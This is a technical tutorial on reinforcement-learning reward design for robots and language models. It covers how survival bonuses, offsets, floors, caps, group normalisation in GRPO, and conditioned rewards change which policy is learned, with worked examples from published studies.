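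A bonus can be much smaller than this relative to the task reward. In *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026), a walker that has to clear hurdles receives 1 per step for staying healthy and 10 times its forward speed. At a speed of 1, the bonus is a tenth of the speed reward, so standing still earns much less than moving. In the same paper, a robot hand receives a bonus for as long as it holds a cube that it is supposed to turn, so it could collect the bonus by gripping the cube without ever turning it.

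*Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues, 2024) includes a bonus of 1 per step among the terms that define the task, along with rewards for following the commanded speed and direction. The bonus helps keep the total reward positive despite a long list of penalties. For instance, it roughly offsets the penalty for the body moving up or down at 0.8 m/s.

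### When shifting the reward is harmless

The Farama Foundation gives two pieces of advice for its driving simulator that seem to contradict each other. It recommends rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1, on the grounds that scaling and shifting them does not change the best policy. It also recommends forbidding negative rewards, because an agent that expects a negative return may prefer to end the episode early by crashing. If shifting rewards never changed the best policy, it would not matter whether they were negative.

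Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the ranking of policies. Adding a constant to every reward preserves the ranking only if episodes never end or the agent can't change their length. The advice against negative rewards is for tasks where a collision ends the episode, and in those tasks adding a constant can change the best policy.

Suppose the simulator gives a reward of 0.4 per step at top speed and subtracts 1 for a collision. A car that drives at top speed and crashes at step 20 earns 20 × 0.4 − 1 = 7, while a car that drives at minimum speed for 40 steps without crashing earns 0. To bring the rewards into the range from 0 to 1, the designer adds 1 to each step's reward and divides the result by 1.4. The fast car now earns 19.3 and the slow one 28.6. The shift has reversed their order, in this case in favour of the safer car.

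The simulator's own parking task breaks the rule against negative rewards. Its reward is the negative of the distance to the desired parking position, minus a penalty for any collision, so it is never positive. If a collision ends the episode, its penalty must exceed the total distance penalties for the remaining steps to make crashing worse than continuing. If a car would lose 0.3 per step for another 100 steps, crashing avoids a loss of 30, so a collision penalty of 5 would be too small.

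Adding a constant to every reward can't change the best policy in a task that never ends, but it can make that policy harder to learn. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) found that standard methods performed much worse after such a shift. A shift of c adds c/(1 − γ) to every value the critic has to learn. Subtracting the average reward removed the effect. In language-model training, methods that subtract the mean reward of several attempts also cancel a constant added once to each answer's reward.

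### Offsets in learned rewards

A reward can also contain an offset that nobody chose. In adversarial imitation learning, the agent learns from an expert's demonstrations without a handwritten reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the sign of this reward biases what the agent learns.

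One common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it works like a survival bonus, and the agent may loop near the expert's route to keep collecting it. Another formula, log D, is never positive, so the agent gains by ending the episode early.

Their example has only three places, A, B and a goal. The expert goes from A to B and then to the goal. Another route goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. A discriminator trained to tell the two routes apart settles on these values:

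| Move | D | Reward, −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| B to goal | 2/3 | 1.10 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The discriminator classifies the move back to A as non-expert, but its lowest possible reward is 0, and the detour lets the agent collect the A-to-B reward twice.

A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign. It tends to be negative early in training because the discriminator easily recognises an untrained agent. The agent may therefore still learn to end its episodes. The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues found that a reward with the right sign could give good results in some tasks even without demonstrations.

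*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for such methods, includes two tests based on this work. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or leave early. Every reward is +1 in the first test and −1 in the second. A method biased towards long episodes does well in the first and badly in the second, and a method biased towards short episodes does the reverse.

Kostrikov and colleagues traced the bias to an unstated assumption that everything after an episode ends is worth zero. They removed this assumption by adding a state where the agent stays after the episode and learning a reward for that state too. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out a weakness of this method in tasks that can end in several ways, only some of them successful.

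Learning rewards from people's preferences can also leave a constant offset undetermined. One method asks people to choose between two clips of behaviour, then fits a reward to their choices by comparing the clips' total rewards. If both clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes both totals equally, so the choices can't be used to determine c. Yet *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that c can change the best policy when episodes vary in length, and suggests that this partly explains why episodes are commonly given the same length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes another solution, adding steps with zero reward after an episode ends. Clips that include these steps allow the other rewards to be fitted relative to a fixed zero.

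### Caps that add an offset

A designer can write a speed term that stops growing at 6 m/s in two ways:

bonus = 0.1 × min(v, 6)

penalty = 0.1 × min(v − 6, 0)

The two versions have the same slope at every speed and the same range per step, but the penalty version is always 0.6 lower. This offset makes no difference in an episode of fixed length.

The constant makes a large difference in the task with the goal and the crash. With the penalty, standing still for 200 steps gives a total reward of −120, while a crash from near standstill gives about −11, so a robot that hasn't learned to move will learn to crash. With the bonus, driving in circles at 6 m/s for 200 steps gives 120, compared with 10 + 18 = 28 for reaching the goal at that speed. The Clip rule for scoring reasoning steps has the same form as the penalty, so it favours answers with few steps. The designer should therefore choose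 the constant separately, after choosing a cap.

Subtracting a threshold from the reward for a single event has a similar effect. Code in Rofunc, a robotics library, rewards a walking robot each time a foot lands, to encourage long steps. The reward is the foot's time in the air minus 0.5 seconds, multiplied by a weight. But a 0.4-second step earns −0.1 before weighting, so this term alone gives a robot that never lifts its feet a higher score than one that takes short steps.

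### Flooring the total reward at zero

A designer can replace every negative total reward with zero instead of adding a bonus. LeggedGym-Ex has an option for this, which is on by default in its *legged_robot_config.py*. The framework is based on *legged gym*, Robotic Systems Lab's code for training the four-legged robot ANYmal and others to walk on rough terrain.

The example weights in LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* illustrate the effect. Matching the commanded speed earns up to 1 per second, matching the commanded turn earns up to 0.5, and the torque penalty is 0.0001 times the sum of the squared torques. If a robot commanded to walk straight ahead at 1 m/s instead stands still while applying 40 N·m with each of its 12 motors, it earns 0.02 for speed and 0.5 for not turning but loses 1.92 for torque, a total of −1.40 per second.

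Over a 20-second episode, that adds up to −28, so the robot does better by falling immediately unless the fall itself has a large penalty. With the reward floored at zero, the robot receives zero for staying up. It no longer gains by falling, and it does better by staying up if it can reach a positive total later.

The floor also removes the effect of every penalty once the total falls to zero, which happens at about 21 N·m per motor in the example. A robot that reduces its torque from 40 to 30 N·m still receives zero, and so does one that increases it to 80. The positive terms lose their effect too, since a small improvement in speed doesn't lift the total above zero.

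Once the robot can walk, the floor can favour brief violent movements over steady moderate ones, as a capped penalty can. If two robots each earn 1 per step for walking and incur a total penalty of 10 over ten steps, both total zero without the floor. If one robot incurs a penalty of 1 at every step, the floor leaves its total at zero. If the other incurs all 10 in a single jerk, the floor raises its reward for that step from −9 to 0, and its total rises to 9.

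Rofunc's version of the code records each term before applying the floor, so a large penalty can appear in the training curves even though it had no effect on the agent. A designer who uses a floor should also record how often the total falls below it.

A penalty for falling has to be added after the floor, as in Rofunc's code, or the floor may remove it too. The penalty can also be much smaller than it looks, because Rofunc and LeggedGym-Ex multiply every weight by the length of a step so that rewards per second don't depend on how often the robot acts. That suits terms that apply continuously, but a fall happens only once. With steps of 0.02 seconds, a fall penalty of 10 becomes 0.2, the same size as the reward for ten steps of perfect speed matching at a weight of 1.

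*An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) multiplies a survival reward of 0 or 1 by an energy factor between 0 and 1, so the result can't be negative and doesn't need a floor. If the energy factor shrinks smoothly as the robot uses more energy, saving energy continues to increase the reward.

### Choosing how to handle the offset

The simplest solution is to make every episode the same length. If the robot in the first table continues to receive −1 per step until step 200, even after reaching the goal or crashing, its returns are −190 for the goal, −210 for the crash and −200 for idling. This ranks the three outcomes in the same order as with no offset. The code can add the penalties for the remaining steps as a lump sum when the episode ends, so the simulation doesn't have to keep running.

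This cancels the offset completely, including any pressure to finish sooner that the designer wanted. To keep a time cost, the designer can apply the lump sum only to failures, so that reaching the goal gives a return of −20, crashing −210 and idling −200. With a survival bonus, the designer instead adds the remaining bonus only on success, so that reaching the goal gives 210, idling 200 and crashing −8.

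Even when episodes have a fixed length, the agent can still change when it receives each reward. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a robot has a set time to reach a target, earns its main reward at the end and incurs larger penalties while walking than while standing. Because of discounting, the robot gains by delaying the walk. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 10 counts as only 1.3 if it comes 200 steps later. The designers added a penalty for stalling.

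As with shaping, a time limit that only keeps training episodes short should not count as a true termination. If a healthy robot earns 1 per step and γ is 0.99, its discounted future reward is about 100, but only 1 if the code treats the next step as the last. A critic whose input doesn't include the elapsed time would have to learn both values for the same posture. Chen and colleagues therefore mark such endings as time-outs in their parkour system. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* excludes time-outs from its termination term.

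If episode length has to vary, the designer should set the offset by comparing the returns for finishing, failing early and idling. *LEAP* (Gökbakan, Caron and Souères, 2026) trains a four-legged robot to find a goal on terrain with pits, and its reward is easy to check this way. Success adds 1, progress towards the goal adds at most 1 in a successful episode, a fall subtracts 2.5 and each step subtracts 0.002.

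| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal from the usual start in 300 steps | 1 + 1 − 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Idles for 600 steps | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Falls almost at once | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The step counts are examples, but the order holds for a wide range of them. The penalty for a fall equals the time penalty for 1,250 steps, or just over two minutes at ten steps per second, so falling early gives a higher return only if the agent would otherwise idle for longer than that. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for idling forever would be only 0.2, so falling would never give a higher return.

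Gökbakan and colleagues found that neither the time cost nor the success bonus measurably affected the policy. Discounting already makes early progress worth more than late progress, so a designer can try training without a time cost before tuning one.

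## Reward scale and normalisation that cancels a cap

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank, but it can change how well training finds the best one. Some algorithms also rescale rewards separately for each problem. This can undo a small weight or a tight cap by enlarging the auxiliary term before the model learns from it.

### What the overall scale changes

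Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the advantages ten times larger, and under plain gradient descent each policy update also becomes ten times larger. Optimisers such as Adam divide each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which cancels most of the effect of a constant factor. This works less well when the scale changes suddenly, such as when an agent first earns a large reward.

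The critic's squared error grows a hundredfold. If the policy and the critic share a network, fitting the critic can then hinder improvements to the policy. Rare large returns can also distort the critic's other estimates, as the Pendubot's uncapped speed penalty did.

The scale also determines how much an entropy bonus matters. Suppose one action earns 1 and another earns 0, and the designer adds 0.5 times the policy's entropy. The best policy then chooses the better action with probability

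1/(1 + e^(−1/0.5)) = 88%

Dividing the rewards by 10 lowers this probability to 55%, close to a coin toss, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to almost 100%. Many language-model setups penalise drift from the original model, and the strength of that penalty depends on the reward scale in the same way. A designer who rescales the reward should multiply these weights by the same factor.

The size of the advantages can also affect whether training converges. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on several rewards at once, with a method whose last step rescales the advantages across each batch of problems. Without that step, training occasionally failed to converge.

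### Group normalisation step by step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training language models on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in 2024. It has no critic and judges each answer against other answers to the same problem:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often between 4 and 16.
2. The reward formula gives each answer a total, including any auxiliary terms.
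3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each total.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the totals spread.

In symbols, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/(s + ε)

where r̄ is the mean, s is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number, such as 0.000001, that prevents division by zero. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage.

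Dividing by s gives problems a similar influence on training, whatever units their rewards use. In any group whose totals differ, the average squared advantage is almost exactly 1, so the relative differences between rewards within the group matter, while their absolute size has practically no effect.

A group of four answers has auxiliary rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. If all four fail, these are also their total rewards. The mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is about 0.0187, so the last answer's advantage is 0.03/0.0187 = 1.60. The table compares this with a case where the designer has cut the auxiliary term tenfold and a case where the first two answers succeed and each earn an extra 1.

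| Answer | Auxiliary reward | Advantage if all fail | All fail, term cut tenfold | First two succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.07 | −1.07 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.01 | −0.53 | −0.53 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | −1.03 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.60 | 1.60 | −0.97 |

When two of the four answers succeed, the standard deviation is about 0.49, so a difference of 0.01 in the auxiliary reward changes the advantage by only 0.02. When all four fail, the same difference changes it by 0.53, 26 times as much. Cutting the auxiliary term tenfold doesn't help in that case, because the standard deviation also shrinks tenfold. Even after a ten-thousandfold cut, when ε begins to matter, the last answer's advantage would still be about 1.05.

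The same thing happens when all four succeed, since the 1 they have in common disappears with the mean. (Some code computes the standard deviation with n − 1 in place of n. The advantages in the failing group are then −0.93, −0.46, 0 and 1.39.)

How often this matters depends on group size and problem difficulty. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, all four attempts fail in 41% of groups of four, but all sixteen fail in only 2.8% of groups of sixteen. The average success rate can be misleading, because a model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the others averages 50%, yet every one of its groups is uniform.

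### A cap of 0.05 that has full strength

Gwak and Ritter (2026) worked out the algebra for an auxiliary term with a strict cap in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*. They trained a small language model on 30 competition problems without giving it the correct answers. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the most common answer counted as correct. A solution earned 1 if its answer matched the most common one and −1 if it didn't.

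Agreeing solutions also received an adjustment of λb, where λ is 0.1 and b is a score clipped between −0.5 and 0.5. In one version, the score favoured solutions in which the model's uncertainty varied widely overall but changed smoothly from one part to the next. The adjustment can't exceed 0.05 in either direction, so an agreeing solution earns at least 0.95, while a disagreeing one earns −1.

If all eight solutions agree, each reward is 1 + λbᵢ. The mean is 1 + λb̄ and the standard deviation is λs, where s is now the standard deviation of the scores. The advantage is therefore

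Aᵢ = λ(bᵢ − b̄)/(λs + ε) = (bᵢ − b̄)/(s + ε/λ)

With ε = 0.000001, ε/λ is 0.00001, which is negligible unless the scores are almost identical. The weight λ has in effect disappeared.

If some solutions disagree, the difference between a reward and the group's mean is

Rᵢ − R̄ = 2(gᵢ − ḡ) + λ(bᵢ − b̄)

where g is 1 for an agreeing solution and 0 for the rest. The standard deviation then comes mostly from g, so λ no longer cancels. Suppose half of the agreeing solutions receive the maximum adjustment and half the minimum, a difference of 0.1. In a unanimous group, that difference changes the advantage by 1.87. If two of the eight solutions disagree, it changes the advantage by only 0.11.

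When all the solutions in a group agree on an answer, every advantage is zero without the adjustment, and the model learns nothing from the group. The adjustment lets the model learn from these groups, but only about the auxiliary preference, even if the shared answer is wrong.

Training didn't collapse in this case. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 27.6% with the adjustment, 25.5% without it, and 26.0% with random scores in its place. In Gwak and Ritter's uncertainty analysis, the gain over training without the adjustment was smaller, at 1.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.25 to 2.85). The model made only two passes through the 30 problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer training.

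### A small reward that took over training

In longer training, the same cancellation can ruin an agent. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game. An agent has up to 50 steps and earns 10 for completing the task. At each step, it also predicts features of what it will observe next, such as its location. The prediction gets a score Φ between 0 and 1, and the auxiliary reward is the change in that score:

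λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

Over an episode, the changes add up to the last score minus the first. With λ = 0.1, the total lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the auxiliary range is at most 0.2, or 2% of the reward for success. By the earlier bound, this term could lower the best policy's success rate by at most 2 percentage points. The guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply, despite the similar formula, because the score depends on the model's own predictions.

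Without the prediction reward, a 4-billion-parameter model completed 49.5% of its tasks at the end of training. With the reward weighted at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, it completed 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0%. The largest advantages were about 7 to 9 at all three weights, with no trend. Smaller and larger models also collapsed, and so did training with groups of 8 and 16.

The bound on the loss still holds for the policy with the highest return, but the agents ended up far from that policy. When every attempt in a group fails, much of the remaining difference between attempts is in their predictions. Training therefore favours predictable behaviour. The agent explores less and fails more often, which produces more groups without a success. In the run with groups of eight, the share of groups without a success rose from 50–60% early in training to 100%.

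Wang compared a collapsed agent with a healthy one of the same size. The collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for the healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time instead of 21%. It also followed the rules better: 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3%. A designer who watched only prediction accuracy and rule-following would have thought the collapsed agent was doing well, so Wang's early-warning rule combines several signs.

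The bound on the episode total gave no protection partly because the algorithm never normalised that total. It normalised individual steps instead, using the mean and standard deviation across all four attempts, up to 200 steps in total. The changes in Φ cancel when summed over an episode, but the individual changes can still vary widely. A designer who caps an episode total should check which quantity the algorithm normalises.

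The totals also included a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid action, so failed attempts differed in more than their predictions. The agents without a prediction reward had the same penalty and didn't collapse, which suggests that the prediction reward caused the collapse.

When random numbers with a similar spread replaced the prediction scores, success fell to 23.4%, but the agent never got stuck at zero. Full-strength noise is therefore harmful by itself, but a lasting collapse seems to require a term that the agent can learn to control. Slowly reducing the prediction weight to zero also failed, because the agent was already declining when the weight had fallen only to 0.068. A faster reduction, completed before the decline usually begins, left success at 40.1%.

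The auxiliary term can take over whenever it varies more within a group than the primary reward does, even if the primary rewards aren't identical. WebShop, a simulated online shop, gives partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, so attempts rarely tie. The prediction reward still lowered success from 60.4% to 1.0% in a small version of the shop and from 29.2% to 0.5% in the full one.

### Length penalties on wrong answers

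The brevity experiments in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* also used GRPO, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 1,200 steps with groups of 16 answers. A right answer earned 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. In some runs, wrong answers lost up to β depending on their length. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of the test problems and averaged 5,553 tokens.

| β | Accuracy at step 400 | At step 800 | At step 1,200 | Tokens at step 1,200 |
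|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6% | 87.0% | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 87.8% | 67.8% | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8% | 82.8% | 66.2% | 1,453 |

According to the paper, the collapse comes from applying the penalty to wrong answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, the penalty is the main remaining difference between their rewards, so group normalisation scales it up to full strength even when β is only 0.01. Across a wider set of rewards, training collapsed in all eight tests with a continuously varying length term on wrong answers, and in one of the six without one.

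The table is weaker evidence. One of the two runs without the penalty also collapsed, and it ended with lower accuracy than any run with the penalty. Each nonzero value of β has only one run. In mixed groups, a β of 0.01 can change a wrong answer's advantage by only about 0.02, while the brevity bonus can change a right answer's advantage by about 0.67. The bonus may therefore have caused much of the shortening in all five runs.

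The direction of the penalty is also unclear. The formula printed for these runs subtracts β(1 − length/L) from a wrong answer, where L is the maximum length. This deduction shrinks as the answer gets longer, so a group of wrong answers would teach the model to write more. The paper's analysis instead uses a deduction of β × length. If the code followed the printed formula, the penalty can't explain why the answers became so short. Another reward in the comparison did penalise length, subtracting 0.3 × length/L from every answer, and the model trained with it ended at 68.0% accuracy with 561 tokens.

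To prevent the collapse, the researchers gave the brevity bonus only to right answers. The target length followed the recent average length of right answers. The weight started at 0.02, grew by 2% at a time while accuracy held and shrank by 5% when accuracy fell by two percentage points or more. This run ended at 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens. However, the weight cancels in groups where every answer is right, for the same reason as λ above, so changing it affects only groups that mix right and wrong answers.

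### Why the advantages cannot diverge

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* argues that the advantages in uniform groups diverge to infinity as the answers approach the same length. For two wrong answers, it first finds advantages of size 1. It then lets the standard deviation shrink to zero while treating the difference in length as fixed. But with two answers, the standard deviation is half the difference, so both shrink together and the advantages stay at 1 and −1.

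There is a limit for groups of any size. Let d be the distance of one total from the mean of n totals. The deviations of the others must add up to −d, so their squares add up to at least d²/(n − 1). Including d² itself, the sum of squares is at least d²n/(n − 1). Dividing by n − 1 gives the variance, and taking the square root gives

d/s ≤ (n − 1)/√n

For n = 16 answers, no advantage can be larger than 3.75. If the code divides by n when it computes the variance, the limit is √(n − 1), or about 3.87. An answer reaches the limit when all the others tie and it alone differs.

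The limit also explains the advantages measured in the household tasks, which were 7 to 9. The limit is 1.5 with four items and about 14 with 200, so these values are possible only if the code normalises steps rather than whole episodes. A designer can use the same check to find out what an unfamiliar training program normalises.

The advantages don't shrink as the answers become more alike. The shorter of two wrong answers gets an advantage of 1 whether they differ by 1,000 tokens or by one. Training therefore keeps pushing just as hard towards shorter answers until the rewards are exactly equal. This steady pressure could cause a collapse over hundreds of steps without any unusually large update.

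### Five ways to change the normalisation

The next table applies several methods to the four answers from the first example. "Separate" normalises the primary reward and the auxiliary term independently within the group, then adds the results, with a weight on the auxiliary one.

| Method | Advantages if all fail | Advantages if the first two succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 | 0.99, 1.01, −1.03, −0.97 |
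| Subtract the mean only | −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.03 | 0.48, 0.49, −0.50, −0.47 |
| Separate, equal weights | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 | −0.07, 0.47, −1.00, 0.60 |
| Separate, weight of 0.1 | −0.11, −0.05, 0, 0.16 | 0.89, 0.95, −1.00, −0.84 |
| Skip groups with equal primary rewards | No update | 0.99, 1.01, −1.03, −0.97 |
| Use ranks | −1.15, −0.32, 0.32, 1.15 | 0.32, 1.15, −1.15, −0.32 |

Subtracting only the mean keeps the proportions the designer chose, but normalising each reward separately and then weighting them equally can reverse those proportions. The last answer fails, yet its advantage of 0.60 is higher than either success's, because normalisation has made an auxiliary reward of 0.05 count as much as a success worth 1. The designer has to apply the weight after normalising, since a weight or cap on the size of the raw term has little or no effect.

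The rank method comes from *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It replaces each reward with the value that its rank would have in a normal distribution. This limits the effect of outliers, since no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 1.53, compared with 2.65 under standard normalisation. But it also discards the size of every difference. In the mixed group, the gap between the two successes is 0.83, larger than the gap of 0.64 between the weaker success and the better failure. The method is therefore risky when an auxiliary term is supposed to stay small, unless that term leaves many answers tied.

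### Conflicting evidence on the remedies

Wang tested most of these changes on the household tasks, using the 4-billion-parameter model and a prediction weight of 0.1.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Standard GRPO with prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Mean only, with prediction reward | 51.6% |
| Mean only, no prediction reward | 52.6% |
| Groups without a success skipped | 39.6% |
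| Separate normalisation, two runs | 31.2% and 42.2% |
| PPO with a critic | 37.5% |

Removing the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse completely, but the prediction reward then added nothing. The change has to be made from the start. When Wang made it in an agent that had already collapsed, success stayed at 0% in all 11 later checks, because every group failed and the primary reward gave the agent nothing to learn from. Most of these results come from single runs, so the differences between the healthy methods are uncertain.

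Noise is another reason not to divide by the standard deviation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, note that a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus some error. When several answers are about equally good, most of the difference between their scores is error, and the division enlarges it to the size of a real difference in quality. In their tests on open-ended writing, subtracting only the mean raised a standard GRPO model's win rate on one benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%. On mathematics problems with exact rewards of 0 or 1, the change made no clear difference.

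Liu and colleagues got a different outcome in their tool-calling experiments. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a reward of 0 or 1 for the right format and a reward between −3 and 3 for correctness. Their method, GDPO, normalises the two rewards separately, adds them and then normalises the sums across the whole batch. Their figures are averages over five runs.

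| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Standard GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Mean only | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The model never learned the format when only the mean was subtracted. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but the reward sizes suggest another possible cause, which they didn't test. The correctness reward has a range of 6 and the format reward a range of 1, so format keeps only a small share of the signal unless the rewards are also divided by their standard deviation. That division gives format full strength in every group whose answers are equally correct. The same effect ruined the household agents, but it may have helped this model learn the format.

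The format reward is also safer to strengthen because it hardly conflicts with a correct tool call, and it stops affecting the advantages once every answer in a group has the right format. By contrast, the prediction scores in the household tasks kept varying while success was falling. Another of Wang's agents earned a reward for the confidence it stated, and it soon stated high confidence every time. That left normalisation almost no differences in this reward to enlarge, and the agent did not collapse. However, in a later and larger test it completed only 38.6% of tasks, compared with 42.9% for the matching agent without the reward.

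Separate normalisation is harder to judge because its results are mixed. GDPO beat standard GRPO on both measures in tool calling, though by less with a model twice the size. In the household tasks, the version with a limited auxiliary part prevented the collapse but did worse than leaving the prediction reward out. In the larger test, its two runs completed 27.9% and 32.1% of tasks, while the matching runs without the reward completed 42.9% and 40.7%. Normalising a term separately enlarges its differences in every group, even when they have become meaningless. If all groups in a batch fail, GDPO's final step also cancels the auxiliary weight, because that weight then multiplies every advantage in the batch.

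Skipping uniform groups removes the worst cases but discards data. In Wang's experiment, it discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step, which may be why success stayed about 10 percentage points below the level reached without a prediction reward. The filter needs to check whether the primary rewards are equal. If it checks the total rewards instead, it will keep a group of failures whose auxiliary rewards differ only slightly.

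Algorithms that don't divide by a single group's standard deviation also avoided the collapse. PPO with a critic reached 37.5%, though there is no PPO run without the prediction reward for comparison. A method that normalises over the whole batch reached 48.4%, compared with 55.2% without the prediction reward. In a large batch, some attempts usually succeed, so the primary reward still contributes to the standard deviation. This protection weakens if successes become very rare.

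Wang also took the prediction task out of the reward and trained the model directly on the correct predictions in a separate update, so the advantages couldn't enlarge its effect. Three runs completed between 50.0% and 69.3% of tasks, but training on random words instead worked at least as well, so the benefit didn't come from learning to predict. With a model twice the size, two of three runs trained on the correct predictions collapsed to completing no tasks.

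### Placing a cap so that answers tie

A cap can still work under group normalisation if ordinary answers reach it. Suppose four correct answers have 800, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,800 tokens, and each earns a bonus of 0.3 × (1 − length/8,000). Their advantages are 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60, and lowering the 0.3 weight doesn't change them. But if the bonus stops growing below 2,000 tokens, all four answers earn the same bonus, so their advantages are zero.

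If the longest answer has 3,000 tokens instead, its advantage is −1.73 and the other three get 0.58 each. Training strongly discourages the long answer and stops doing so once every answer is below 2,000 tokens. The size of the bonus hardly matters in such a group, so the designer should choose the length at which the cap takes effect.

This may be why rewards with a simple length threshold remained stable in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. The paper attributes the stability to the threshold having no slope for training to follow, but GRPO doesn't differentiate the reward. A group with answers on both sides of a threshold still produces large advantages, which disappear only when all the answers are on the same side.

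If wrong answers can also earn the bonus, a cap of this kind wouldn't stop the model from learning to shorten a group of long, wrong answers until they reached the cap. Giving the bonus only for right answers removes that incentive, and Liu and colleagues found that this condition controlled a length reward more predictably than a lower weight did.

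## Conditions, products and priority rules

A cap limits how much an auxiliary term can add to the reward, but the agent still receives the term when it fails at the main task. In the ball-striking example with the bonus capped at 0.6, a miss at 6 m/s earns the same speed bonus as a hit at that speed. If that is a problem, the designer can make the bonus depend on success or build the priority of the goals into the learning algorithm.

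### Paying the bonus only for a hit

A conditioned reward adds the auxiliary term only when the primary reward has reached a set level. Suppose the robot gets its speed bonus of 0.1v only if it hits the target. Its expected return and the derivative are

J(v) = (1 − v²/400)(1 + 0.1v)

J′(v) = 0.1(1 − v²/400) − (v/200)(1 + 0.1v)

The first part of the derivative is the bonus gained from one more metre per second, which the robot now collects only on shots that hit. The second part is the loss from the extra misses, on each of which the robot now loses the bonus as well as the reward for the hit. The two parts are equal at about 8.7 m/s, where the robot hits 81% of the time.

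Multiplying the reward terms gives v for a hit and zero for a miss. The expected return is then v(1 − v²/400), which is highest at about 11.5 m/s, where the hit rate is 67%.

The table compares these rewards with the sums from earlier, on the original shot and on the harder and easier ones.

| Reward | Original shot | Harder shot | Easier shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, no cap | 20 m/s, 0% hits | 20 m/s, 0% | 20 m/s, 75% |
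| Sum, bonus capped at 0.6 | 6 m/s, 91% | 5 m/s, 75% | 6 m/s, 98% |
| Bonus only for a hit | 8.7 m/s, 81% | 3.3 m/s, 89% | 20 m/s, 75% |
| Speed times hit | 11.5 m/s, 67% | 5.8 m/s, 67% | 20 m/s, 75% |
| Capped bonus, only for a hit | 6 m/s, 91% | 3.3 m/s, 89% | 6 m/s, 98% |

With the condition or the product, the robot no longer gains by missing at full speed. But on the original shot, the capped sum gives more hits than either. The condition does better on the harder shot, where the best speed is below the cap and a miss needs to reduce the reward more. The cap and the condition together give the highest hit rate in every column.

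The conditioned reward is also a product, the hit times (1 + 0.1v). Because of the 1, even a slow hit earns a reward of at least 1. As the weight on speed grows, the 1 matters less and the best speed approaches that of the plain product. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.1, the robot shoots at 11.2 m/s and hits 69% of the time, and no weight raises the best speed above 11.5 m/s. In the plain product, the weight has no effect on the best speed, so the designer can't use it to lower the speed.

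A condition also gives a better guarantee than a sum. Let success earn S and let the bonus lie between 0 and b. Write p* for the best attainable success rate and p̂ for the success rate of the policy with the highest return. That policy earns at most p̂(S + b), and the most reliable policy earns at least p*S, so

p̂ ≥ p* × S/(S + b)

With a bonus of up to 0.6, the robot must still hit at least 62.5% of the time, compared with 40% for the sum. Without the cap, b is 2 and the minimum hit rate falls to a third, while the sum sets no minimum.

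The conditioned term should be a bonus, not a penalty. If only successes are penalized, a success with a large penalty can earn less than a failure, as with the correct 12,000-token answer that earned −0.2.

A condition also removes any guidance the term gave to an agent that never succeeds. On the harder shot, an agent that starts at 15 m/s misses at every speed it tries and earns zero reward. Conditions therefore suit preferences about how to succeed. Potential-based shaping works better for hints that help the agent reach its first success.

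### A table tennis robot that learned to smash

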